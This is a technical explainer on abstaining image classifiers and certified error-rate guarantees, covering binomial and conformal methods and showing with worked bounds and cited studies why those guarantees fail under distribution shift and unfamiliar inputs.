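# Why abstention guarantees fail under distribution shift and adversarial inputs

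## How an image classifier abstains and what its guarantee says

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Even good classifiers make mistakes, and in many settings abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A clinic can pass a doubtful scan to a doctor, and a mail sorter can pass an unreadable envelope to a clerk. Engineers therefore build a selective classifier, which pairs the classifier with a rule, called the rejector, that decides whether to answer or abstain on each image. Using labelled images held back from training, they can also give a statistical guarantee that the error rate among answered images will stay below a level the user picks. The guarantee assumes that the images met in use come from the same source as the held-back ones and that nobody has tampered with them, but this is often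 false in real deployments.

C. K. Chow studied abstention for character recognition in 1957 and worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Under his rule, a machine answers only if the probability of the most likely label exceeds 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining relative to the penalty for an error. With c = 0.2, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it answers only when that probability is above 0.8. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice.

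### Scores, thresholds and coverage

A rejector usually uses a confidence score in place of the true probability. The score is computed from the model for each input and is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers, one per label, that sum to one. The largest of these is the standard confidence score. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the score only has to rank images well. For example, a network that scores 0.99 on every image it gets right and 0.95 on every image it gets wrong is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 would separate the two groups perfectly.

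For example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs might give ten test photographs confidence scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.52. In this example, it is wrong on the photographs with scores 0.88, 0.66 and 0.52.

| Threshold | Images answered | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
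| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Selective risk tends to fall as the threshold rises, though not at every step. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removes two correct answers but keeps a high-confidence mistake, so the risk goes up.

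The area under the curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Here it is 0.128. A score that put all three mistakes last would reduce it to 0.065. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with this perfect ordering. They find that rescaling the scores, a common remedy for overconfidence, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order. Still, ordinary scores can work well on familiar images. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) plot the curve for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour images in ten classes. The network gets about 5% of its answers wrong at full coverage and about 0.5% at 80% coverage.

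### Certifying a threshold

In the table, a threshold of 0.90 gives no errors, but that result is based on only four photographs. When someone picks the threshold that performs best on a small labelled sample, its performance there is partly due to luck. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured this effect in simulations with 200 labelled points and a target error rate of 5%. Thresholds that met the target on those points had error rates above 5% on fresh data in 49 to 73% of trials.

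A certified threshold comes with a proof that bounds its selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv's "selection with guaranteed risk" procedure brought such thresholds to deep networks. The user supplies a trained classifier and a calibration set of labelled images not used in training, then chooses two numbers. The target risk, α, is the highest error rate the guarantee allows on answered inputs. The failure probability, δ, is the allowed chance of drawing a calibration set that produces a threshold whose selective risk exceeds α.

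The procedure first scores every calibration image and sorts the images by score. Any candidate threshold then accepts some number n of them, of which k carry a wrong prediction. The observed rate k/n may be too low by chance, so the procedure replaces it with an upper bound b, the solution of

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ′

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were b. Suppose 2 of 100 accepted images are wrong. If the true rate were 6.2%, the chance of 2 or fewer errors would be only 5%. With δ′ at 5%, the bound is therefore 6.2%, about three times the observed rate. This is called the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, bound.

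Trying many thresholds requires a correction, because each bound has a chance δ′ of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low grows with the number tried. If the search tries N candidates and each bound gets δ′ = δ/N, the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. This is the Bonferroni correction. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep N small by using a binary search to look for the largest accepted set whose bound is within α. The search starts in the middle of the sorted list, then moves to a more lenient threshold when the bound is within α and to a stricter one when it isn't. With 5,000 calibration images, this takes only 13 steps. If no candidate's bound is within α, the only certified system is one that always abstains.

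The main 2017 result used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With δ = 0.001 and about 25,000 calibration images, the procedure certified a 2% top-5 error rate for the network ResNet-50 at 59% coverage. In top-5 scoring, an answer counts as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. When only the single best guess counted, a 2% target left only 26% coverage. The networks are now out of date, but the procedure has changed little.

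*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests five scores on CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.05 split over 315 candidate rules. The candidate thresholds came from separate data and were fixed before anyone looked at a calibration label. With a 5% error target and 1,000 calibration images, thresholding on softmax entropy (a measure of how evenly the network spreads its output over the labels) let the classifier answer 84.8% of test images, of which it got 2.05% wrong. The observed error is well under the target because the bound is conservative by design. With only 250 calibration images, two of the five scores yielded no certified threshold.

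Two later frameworks generalise the procedure. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, and accepts the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. This allows corrections less conservative than Bonferroni's. One of them tests thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, such as from strictest to loosest, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first hypothesis it cannot reject. It can accept a threshold whose risk exceeds α only if it accepts the first such threshold in the order, and the probability of that is at most δ.

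The other framework bounds an average. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) controls the expected loss on the next input, and as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, the expectation runs over the calibration data as well as the test point. There is no separate δ. The original method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious; without that property, the expected loss can come out almost as large as the loss scale allows. Selective risk lacks the property, as the cats and dogs showed. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the approach to selective classification at the price of an extra term. The error rate on answered inputs is at most

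α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

where n is now the size of the whole calibration set, and K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the threshold moves when one data point drops out. If the score ranks images sensibly, K should be small.

### What alpha and delta each cover

Write R(t) for the true selective risk at threshold t, that is, the probability of a wrong prediction given a score of at least t. If T is the threshold that the procedure picks, the promise is

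Pr( R(T) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the system's error rate on the inputs it answers is at most α, provided those inputs come from the calibration distribution.

α limits the error rate among future answered images. δ limits the chance that the calibration set, which is drawn once, produces a threshold whose true risk is above α. If a thousand hospitals each collected their own calibration set with δ = 0.001, we would expect at most about one to get such a threshold. That hospital's risk would stay above α for as long as it used the threshold.

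Researchers can only estimate R(T) from the error rate on a finite test set. A violation is a test run in which that rate exceeds α, and a single violation proves little. Geifman and El-Yaniv's tables contain none, but some runs came close. With a 7% top-5 target on ImageNet, the network VGG-16 had a test error of 6.94% on roughly 23,000 answered images. Sampling noise alone moves the rate by about 0.2 percentage points on that many images, so a different test set of the same size could have put a sound threshold slightly over the target. Violations in far more than a share δ of repeated runs would suggest that the guarantee had failed.

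The guarantee is also an average over the calibration distribution, which is probably the easiest part to misread. A 5% guarantee does not mean that each answer has at least a 95% chance of being right. Suppose that 96% of the answered images are of a common type with a 1% error rate, and the other 4% are of a rare type that the classifier always gets wrong. The overall error rate is 4.96%, so the guarantee holds. Zhou and Wang describe such a guarantee as an "on-average" statement over the calibration mixture, and they found a real case among detectors of AI-generated images. At a certified threshold with a 20% target, the share of fakes among images accepted as real ranged from 0–2% for some image generators to 23–30% for others.

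### How many clean answers a certificate needs

The most favourable case, an accepted set without a single error, shows how much data a certificate takes. With k = 0 the binomial equation shrinks to (1 − b)^n = δ′, and the bound stays within α when

n ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − α))

Zhou and Wang calculate the required number of accepted points for 200 calibration points, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.1. Each calibration point supplies a candidate threshold, so δ′ = 0.1/200 = 0.0005. The numerator is 7.60 and the denominator is 0.105, so the guarantee requires 73 accepted points with no errors. A single error would raise the requirement to 96.

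Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula common in textbooks, adds √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. With no observed errors, it needs n ≥ ln(1/δ′)/(2α²), or about 380 points. Only 200 exist, so this bound could not certify even a perfect classifier. Halving α to 0.05 raises Hoeffding's requirement to 1,520 points and the other bound's to 149.

The search over thresholds accounts for part of the exact requirement of 73 accepted images. Testing thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full δ of 0.1, would cut the requirement to 22, as long as the first threshold tested accepts at least that many images. The ImageNet experiment in *Learn then Test* therefore skips every threshold that accepts fewer than 25.

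### Conformal sets

A second way to abstain uses a conformal set, which is a set of labels built to contain the true label with a stated probability, called its containment rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the simplest method. Each calibration image gets a score of one minus the softmax value of its true label, which is large when the network is badly wrong. The cutoff q is the score with slightly more than a share 1 − α of the scores at or below it. With 500 images and α = 0.1, q is the 451st smallest score. For a new image, the set holds every label whose softmax value is at least 1 − q. The containment rate is then at least 1 − α, however poor the network is.

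A rejector based on this set answers when the set holds exactly one label and abstains when it holds more. If q is 0.7, a photograph with 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog gets both labels, so the system abstains. It also abstains when the set is empty, which can happen with some images.

The containment rate, however, covers all images, including those on which the system abstains, while selective risk covers only the images it answers. The misses may be concentrated in the single-label sets. If α is 5% and half the images get single-label sets, up to 10% of the answers could be wrong.

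Conformal prediction can also reject many more inputs than a plain threshold. In the lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich reports an unpublished test on handwritten digits in which the conformal rule rejected 72% of inputs and a plain threshold rejected 33.4%. The two methods were not compared at the same error rate, since the conformal sets missed the true digit 0.03% of the time and the thresholded classifier erred 0.13% of the time. Dietterich concludes that conformal prediction is a poor tool for rejection, pending more experiments.

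*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines the two routes in a system that first abstains on low-confidence images and then builds prediction sets for the rest. Conformal guarantees need exchangeable data, meaning data whose joint distribution stays the same when their order is shuffled. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but selecting some of them can break exchangeability unless the selection rule treats the calibration points and the new point alike.

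### How deployment data can differ

The binomial certificates assume that the calibration and deployment data are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the conformal certificates assume that the data are exchangeable. A distribution shift is any difference between the calibration and deployment distributions. One measure of its size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

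In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input does not. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts disease from MRI scans. It is calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used where 5% of patients are infants.

In a label shift, the classes change in frequency, but the images within each class look as they did before. This happens, for example, when a screening system is calibrated on a sample in which half the patients are ill and then used on a population in which one in a hundred is ill.

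An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the training data, and it often belongs to none of the model's classes. If the classifier of cats and dogs is given a photograph of a bicycle, either label would be wrong, so the only correct response is to abstain.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to change the model's output. The attacker can target the label, or can target the confidence score to change whether the model answers or abstains while leaving its prediction the same.

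## The proof of the guarantee and what is lost when deployment data differ

The guarantees for conformal sets and certified thresholds both have short proofs. In each proof, only one step assumes that the deployment images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The other steps hold under any shift, so replacing that one step with an inequality shows how far the error rate can rise.

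### The rank argument for conformal sets

The proof uses n calibration images and one new image, all scored as before by one minus the softmax value of the true label. The new image has a score even though the system can't compute it without knowing the true label. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give a compact version of the proof in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. They put all n + 1 scores in one list and call an image "strange" if its score is among the k largest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

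1. At most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 images are strange.
2. The conformal set misses the true label only if the new image is strange.
3. The new image is exactly as likely to be strange as each calibration image.
4. The chance of a miss is therefore at most α(n + 1)/(n + 1) = α.

In the earlier example with 500 calibration images and α = 0.1, a new score above the cutoff must rank among the top 50 of the 501 scores. If every rank is equally likely, the chance of a miss is 50/501, or just under 10%.

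Only the third line needs exchangeability, which makes the new score equally likely to take any rank. Suppose the new image comes from a blurrier camera. The network assigns the true label a lower softmax value, so the new score lands near the top of the list more often than a calibration score does. If it lands in the top 50 places 30% of the time, the prediction set misses the true label 30% of the time. The counting in the first two lines is still correct, and the calibration set contains no sign of the change.

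### The independent-draws argument for certified thresholds

The proof for a certified threshold starts with one candidate threshold t, fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. Suppose n calibration images score at least t, and the model's predictions are wrong for k of them.

1. Each accepted calibration image is wrong with probability R(t), independently of the others, so k follows a binomial distribution.
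2. If R(t) is above α, the binomial upper bound comes out at or below α with probability at most δ′.
3. Over N candidates with δ′ = δ/N, the chance that any threshold with a risk above α passes the test is at most δ.
4. R(T), the risk at the chosen threshold, is also the error rate among the images that the system answers in use.

The binomial distribution in the first line requires independent draws and labels that played no part in choosing the candidates. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, enforce this by splitting the data into three parts. They use the first to train the model, the second to fix the list of candidates, and the third only once, to certify. Their certificate also puts a lower bound on coverage. They assume all three parts are independent draws from one distribution and claim no robustness to shift.

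After a shift, the fourth line of the proof no longer holds. The first three lines concern only the calibration distribution, so the certificate is still true of that population, but the system no longer serves it. The δ term offers no protection because it covers only the chance of an unlucky calibration set, and a shift can push the deployed risk above α for every calibration set that the user could have drawn.

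Collecting more calibration data doesn't help either, and it can remove an accidental safety margin. With few images, the binomial bound is loose, so the chosen threshold usually has a true risk well below α. As the number of images grows, the bound tightens and the procedure can choose a threshold whose true risk is almost exactly α. Even a small shift that raises the risk then pushes it above α.

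### How far a shift can raise selective risk

Let P be the calibration distribution of images and labels, and Q the deployment distribution. For a fixed classifier and threshold, let R_P and R_Q be the selective risks under P and Q, and c_P and c_Q the coverages. A short argument bounds R_Q using only the total variation distance, TV(P, Q).

Give every image a number g. If the system answers and is wrong, g is 1 − R_Q. If it answers and is right, g is −R_Q. If it abstains, g is 0. Under Q, a share R_Q of the answers are wrong, so the average of g is

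c_Q · [ R_Q(1 − R_Q) − (1 − R_Q)R_Q ] = 0

Under P, a share R_P of the answers are wrong, and the average is

c_P · [ R_P(1 − R_Q) − (1 − R_P)R_Q ] = c_P · (R_P − R_Q)

The largest and smallest values of g are exactly 1 apart. The average of any such quantity can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. So c_P(R_Q − R_P) is at most TV(P, Q), which gives

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q) / c_P

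Defining g with R_P instead of R_Q gives the same bound with c_Q in the denominator, so the denominator can be the larger of the two coverages. Nobody can improve on this bound without more information about the shift, because the risk rises by exactly ε/c_P if a share ε of all images changes from answered correctly to answered wrongly and nothing else changes.

Dividing by coverage matters because a selective classifier's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, while a shift affects a share of all images. Suppose a system answers 80% of images with a 1% error rate. In deployment, 10% of images are of a new kind, and the system answers 60% of these and gets half of those answers wrong.

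| Kind of image | Share of all images | Answered, as a share of all images | Answered wrongly, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 72% | 0.72% |
| New | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | 78% | 3.72% |

Selective risk is now 3.72/78, or about 4.8%, nearly five times its old value, while coverage has fallen only from 80% to 78%. An operator watching the abstention rate would struggle to notice the change, because sampling noise alone moves coverage by about 1.3 percentage points on a batch of 1,000 images.

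The new kind of image never appeared in calibration, so the total variation distance is 0.1, and the upper bound on the risk is 1% + 0.1/0.8 = 13.5%. The bound is loose here because the system abstained on some of the new images and answered others correctly. If it had answered all of them incorrectly, the risk would have been 13.1%.

The same shift does more damage at low coverage. Suppose a stricter threshold makes the system answer only 20% of familiar images, again getting 1% of those wrong, but the new images score so highly that it still answers 60% of them. Coverage in deployment is then 24%, and wrong answers make up 3.18% of all images. Selective risk is about 13%, below the bound of 51%. Raising the threshold protects against a shift only if it removes new images at least as fast as familiar ones.

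The formula also gives the largest shift under which a target is guaranteed to hold. A system with a 1% risk at 80% coverage stays within a 5% target as long as TV(P, Q) is at most (0.05 − 0.01) × 0.8 = 0.032. Some larger shifts break the target and others don't, and total variation distance alone doesn't determine which. For example, a shift towards easier images lowers the risk, however large the shift is.

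### The matching bound for conformal sets

Barber and colleagues repair the rank argument in the same spirit. They replace the line about equal chances with an inequality. Let S be the list of n + 1 scores, and let Sⁱ be the same list with the new image and calibration image i swapped. The chances that these two images are strange can differ by at most the total variation distance between S and Sⁱ. Averaging over the calibration images gives

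containment rate ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) · Σ (i = 1 to n) TV(S, Sⁱ)

For exchangeable data, every distance in the sum is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the calibration images are independent draws from P and the new image is an independent draw from Q, the loss is at most 2·TV(P, Q). A direct argument removes the factor of two in this case, because changing the distribution of one image out of n + 1 changes the probability of any event by at most TV(P, Q). In the example with 10% new images, sets built to contain the true label 95% of the time would still contain it at least 85% of the time. This bound requires no division by coverage because the conformal guarantee applies to all images, but the division is needed again if the system answers only when the set contains a single label.

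The distance in the formula is between lists of scores, which is never larger than the distance between the images and can be far smaller. If a new scanner adds a border that doesn't affect the network's output, the raw images are completely distinguishable but the scores have the same distribution. The selective bound can be refined in a similar way because its proof uses only three outcomes (answered correctly, answered wrongly, abstained). In the worked example, the distance between the outcome distributions is 0.049 instead of 0.1, which lowers the bound from 13.5% to about 7%. Calculating this distance requires labels from deployment, and anyone who has those can measure the selective risk directly.

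Contaminated calibration data is a much milder problem than contaminated deployment data. Barber and colleagues also study calibration sets in which a share ε of the data is corrupted while the new point is clean. The miss rate is then at most α/(1 − ε), so with α = 5% and ε = 10% it rises to at most 5.6%. If the unusual 10% is in the deployment data instead, the miss rate can reach 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

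Their experiments measure the loss for prediction intervals around numerical forecasts, which rest on the same rank argument. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In the weighted version, each calibration point has a weight fixed in advance, such as 0.99 raised to the power of its age, so that older data counts for less.

| Data | Ordinary method | Weighted method |
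|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| Simulation with gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Australian electricity transfers, 1996–1999 | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| The same electricity data, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| US county votes in 2020, calibrated on the Eastern time zone | 74.3% | 82.0% |

Shuffling the electricity data removes the time order but leaves the values and the forecasting method unchanged. The containment rate then returns to its target, so the time order caused the failure. The election case is the closest to a hospital that calibrates a system on its own patients and then sends it elsewhere. The weights in that case were based on how similar two counties were in 2016, and they recovered only about half of the loss.

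Fixed weights need no estimate of the shift, and the guarantee remains fully valid if no shift occurs. They require a sensible guess about which calibration data resembles the present. If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation at each time step, weights that decay by a factor ρ per step limit the loss of coverage to 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and a movement of 0.0001 per step, that is two percentage points. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size and widens the sets, and if all the weights are zero, the set contains every possible answer. Barber and colleagues state that if the new data bears no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee anything without further assumptions.

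### Reweighting by density ratios

Other repairs use knowledge about the shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration point by its density ratio, w(x), which is how much more common an input like x is in deployment than in calibration. The same idea applies to selective risk, where the deployed risk equals

E_P[ w · 1(answered and wrong) ] / E_P[ w · 1(answered) ]

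In the earlier MRI example, infants make up half of the patients in calibration but only 5% in deployment. An infant scan therefore has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and an adult scan has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Suppose the system answers equally often in both groups and is wrong on 1% of its infant answers and 7% of its adult answers. The selective risk on the calibration set is 4%, which meets a 5% target. The weighted calculation gives 6.7%, the true risk in deployment, without using any deployment labels. However, the uneven weights reduce the information in the data, so 1,000 calibration scans are worth about 550 equally weighted ones.

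This repair assumes covariate shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use similar weights for label shift. Both methods need correct weights. Weights for two age groups can be found by counting, but weights for photographs require estimating a ratio that depends on many thousands of pixel values. If no shift has happened and the estimated weights are wrong, the weighted method can lose a guarantee that the unweighted method would have kept.

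Statisticians who study medical treatments face the same problem. In *Conformal prediction for causal effects of continuous treatments*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2024) predict what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's dose. The weights depend on how likely the original doctor was to choose each dose, which the records usually don't state. Guarantees that assume known probabilities don't hold for estimated ones, and they find that simply plugging in the estimates doesn't account for the extra uncertainty. They build on an earlier result that doesn't require exact weights. The user specifies a limited family of possible reweightings in advance, and the sets keep their containment rate under every shift in that family. For the MRI system, the family could be every possible mix of infants and adults.

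Weighting by density ratios also requires overlap, meaning that any kind of input that occurs in deployment must also be possible in calibration. In the worked example, 10% of deployment images are of a kind that never occurs in calibration, so their density ratio is infinite and reweighting the calibration images cannot account for them.

### Margins for a shift of bounded size

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the deployment distribution lies within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution, so the user doesn't need to know the direction of the shift. It measures this distance with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes total variation distance. The method then makes the prediction sets large enough for the worst distribution within that distance.

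For total variation distance, the user can calculate such a margin from the bounds above. To keep a 90% containment rate under any shift of up to 0.05, the user can calibrate for 95%. For a selective classifier, the user can certify the threshold at a stricter target, α − ε/c, where ε is the largest shift allowed for and c is a lower bound on coverage of the kind that Yu and Liu certify. With α = 5%, ε = 0.02 and c = 0.8, the stricter target is 2.5%.

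If coverage in this example falls to 40%, the stricter target reaches zero and no certificate is possible. Abstaining more makes an ordinary certificate easier to satisfy, because fewer doubtful answers remain, but it can make a certificate with a margin for shift harder to satisfy. If the shift may be as large as α, the margin uses up the whole target at any coverage. A 5% target therefore can't be certified with such a margin when 10% of the images are new, as in the worked example.

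The user also has to choose ε, and the calibration data contain no information about it. From unlabelled deployment images, the user can detect a change in the inputs but not a change in the correct labels.

### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

If labels arrive during use, the system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a level α_t that changes after each prediction:

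α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the latest set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next sets larger. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Starting from 0.05, six misses in a row take the level below zero, so the next set contains every label and cannot miss.

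This feedback gives a guarantee without any assumption about where the data comes from. Adding up the updates shows that the miss rate over the first T images exceeds α by exactly (α_1 − α_(T+1))/(γT). Because α_t never falls below −γ, the miss rate over the first 1,000 images is at most 5.6% with the values above, even if an opponent picks the images.

However, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because online methods of this kind typically control how often the label sets contain the correct label on average over the long run, not at a given moment, as Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026) point out in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*. A method that produced the full set of labels 95% of the time and an empty set the other 5% would meet a 95% long-run target exactly. Just after a shift, the system can respond to errors only once they have happened.

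Abstention raises a further problem because a full set counts as a success. A system could answer one image in ten, get half of those answers wrong and still have a miss rate of 5%, although its selective risk would be 50%. Controlling selective risk this way would need feedback on the answered images, and in many uses nobody checks those. For example, a clinic that sends only the rejected scans to a doctor collects correct labels only for scans the system did not answer.

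### Certifying risk and a minimum coverage together

The repairs so far leave open whether a useful certificate is possible when the weights are unknown. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for a user who requires that at most a share α of the answers be wrong and that the system answer at least a share β of deployment inputs. Without the second requirement, a system could be certified by answering almost nothing.

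The user has n labelled calibration examples and m unlabelled deployment inputs. The shift is a covariate shift in which no input becomes more than B times as common in deployment as in calibration. A procedure either certifies that one threshold from a list fixed in advance meets both requirements, or refuses. It is valid if, for every allowed shift, the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most δ. Always refusing is valid but useless, so the question is when a valid procedure can also certify a threshold.

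Even with unlimited data, coverage has a ceiling. If a rejector accepts deployment inputs in order of their true probability of error, lowest first, the average risk of the accepted inputs rises with coverage. The coverage at which this average reaches α is the most that any rejector can achieve while keeping risk within α. Liu and colleagues call this limit the frontier.

Below the frontier, the data requirement depends on the slack s, the gap between the frontier and the coverage the user demands. It also depends on κ, the amount by which the error probability of inputs near the frontier exceeds α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, certification needs about

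n ≈ β/(κs)² labelled examples and m ≈ β/s² unlabelled inputs

Establishing the risk requires labelled examples, but unlabelled inputs are enough to establish the coverage, because counting how often the system answers takes no labels. With β = 0.6, s = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, the formulas give about 6,000 labelled examples and 240 unlabelled inputs. Halving the slack multiplies both numbers by four. In simulations, the number of labelled examples required scaled as the slack to the power −2.002, almost exactly the −2 that the theory predicts.

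These requirements are lower limits when the procedure is given only B. When it is given the exact weights, a certificate can match these limits up to constant and logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues prove that no procedure can reach the same rate for every shift in the class by collecting enough data to estimate the weights.

### Why unknown weights can defeat any amount of data

The proof builds two kinds of world in which the correct decisions are opposite but the data are nearly identical. It sets α and β to 1/2 and divides part of the input space into very many small cells, arranged in pairs. In each pair, one cell's error probability is somewhat above 1/2 and the other's is equally far below. In deployment, one cell in each pair becomes more common, with a weight of 3/2, and the other becomes less common, with a weight of 1/2.

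In deployment, the error-prone cell of each pair becomes more common in the bad world, and the safer cell becomes more common in the good world. If the cells' error probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the average error over a pair is 0.5 in calibration. In deployment it is (1.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3)/2 = 0.6 in the bad world and (1.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7)/2 = 0.4 in the good one. The construction arranges the remaining inputs so that every threshold with enough coverage exceeds the risk target in the bad world, while one threshold meets both the coverage and risk requirements by a margin in the good world.

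Labelled calibration data shows which cells are error-prone, and unlabelled deployment data shows which cells have become more common. To learn how these two properties are related, a procedure needs both kinds of data from the same pair of cells. For any n and m, the division into cells can be made so fine that the procedure almost never gets both. The distributions of the data in the two worlds are then within a total variation distance of 1/4. A procedure that certified more than half the time in the good world would therefore certify more than a quarter of the time in the bad one, where every certificate is false. This contradicts the procedure's validity when δ is at most 1/8.

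So for every sample size there is a bounded shift under which a valid procedure refuses at least half the time, even though its list contains a good threshold. The slack in these worlds stays at 1/4 however much data the user collects, so the difficulty doesn't come from demanding coverage close to the frontier. The construction is very artificial, with risk and frequency alternating over ever finer cells, and real shifts are probably much smoother. But a procedure can rely on smoothness only if the user assumes it, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

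### An audit with known and estimated weights

Liu and colleagues make certification possible again by assuming that the inputs fall into K groups, fixed in advance, and that the weight is constant within each group. Their procedure estimates the K weights from one portion of the data. It then uses separate data to compute an upper bound on the weighted average of (error − α) over the accepted inputs, with abstentions counting as zero. This average is at most zero exactly when the selective risk is at most α. A threshold passes if the upper bound is below zero by a margin that covers the error in the estimated weights, and if a lower bound on coverage is at least β. If no threshold passes both tests, the procedure does not certify one.

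The audit of the method covered 1,024 simulated settings, with 256 configurations at each of four shift intensities, and used at least 1,000 runs per setting and δ = 0.05. A run counts as a violation if it certifies a threshold that breaks the risk target or the coverage requirement.

| Method | Settings in which it issued certificates | Settings with violations clearly above the allowed rate |
|---|---|---|
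| Exact weights known | 583 | 0 |
| Weights estimated for K groups | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |
| Risk certified without a coverage requirement | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal method | 40 | 40 |
| Worst-case method for a set of shifts | 0 | 0 |

Neither method with a formal guarantee had any violations. This is limited evidence for the method with estimated weights, because it hardly ever issued a certificate. A separate test in easier conditions, with four groups and at least 262,144 examples of each kind, is more informative. In that test the method could certify every time, and none of its 16,297 certificates was false. The weighted conformal method and the one without a coverage requirement were not designed to meet both demands, so their failures show mainly that a guarantee of one kind doesn't provide the other.

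Certification takes much more data when the weights are unknown. In one setting, the method with exact weights certified every time with 16,384 examples, while the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two methods also differ in other details, so estimation may not explain the whole difference. With about a million examples, the method with estimated weights certified every time for four groups, 72% of the time for eight and never for sixteen. A user who uses more groups to describe the shift, to make the assumption more believable, therefore needs more data.

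The certificate also depends on the groups being defined correctly. Liu and colleagues constructed shifts in which the more error-prone inputs within a group had higher weights. The procedure then issued false certificates, and its own checks could not detect the problem.

They also tried the method on real data, using language models that answer questions about a text. The calibration questions came from SQuAD, based on Wikipedia articles, and the deployment questions came from NewsQA, based on news stories. A certificate required at most 10% errors and at least 60% coverage. The procedure refused to issue one in all 1,000 runs for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The deployment labels, which the procedure had not used, later supported the refusals. At 10% errors, Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. Treating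 the estimates as exact would have produced a certificate for Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, with a real error rate of 27.8%.

### Inputs of a kind absent from calibration

All of these results assume that every deployment input could also have appeared in calibration. Liu and colleagues prove a separate limit for the case where a share u of deployment inputs is of a kind that calibration never produces. Labels for that kind are missing from the data, so every answer on it might be right or might be wrong, and no sample size can settle which. If

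u > 1 − (1 − α)β

then a valid procedure must refuse with probability at least 1 − δ.

With α = 5% and β = 80%, the limit on the share of new inputs is 24%. At that limit, familiar inputs make up the other 76%, so the system must also answer new inputs amounting to 4% of the total to reach 80%. If all of those extra answers are wrong, the error rate among its answers is 4/80 = 5%, the maximum allowed, even with no errors on familiar inputs. Any error on familiar inputs lowers the limit.

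Below the limit, a certificate is possible in principle, but only if the rejector can distinguish new inputs from familiar ones and abstains on nearly all the new ones. In the worked example, 90% of the images were familiar, so the system could have reached 80% coverage without answering any new ones. But it answered 60% of the new images because their confidence scores were above its threshold.

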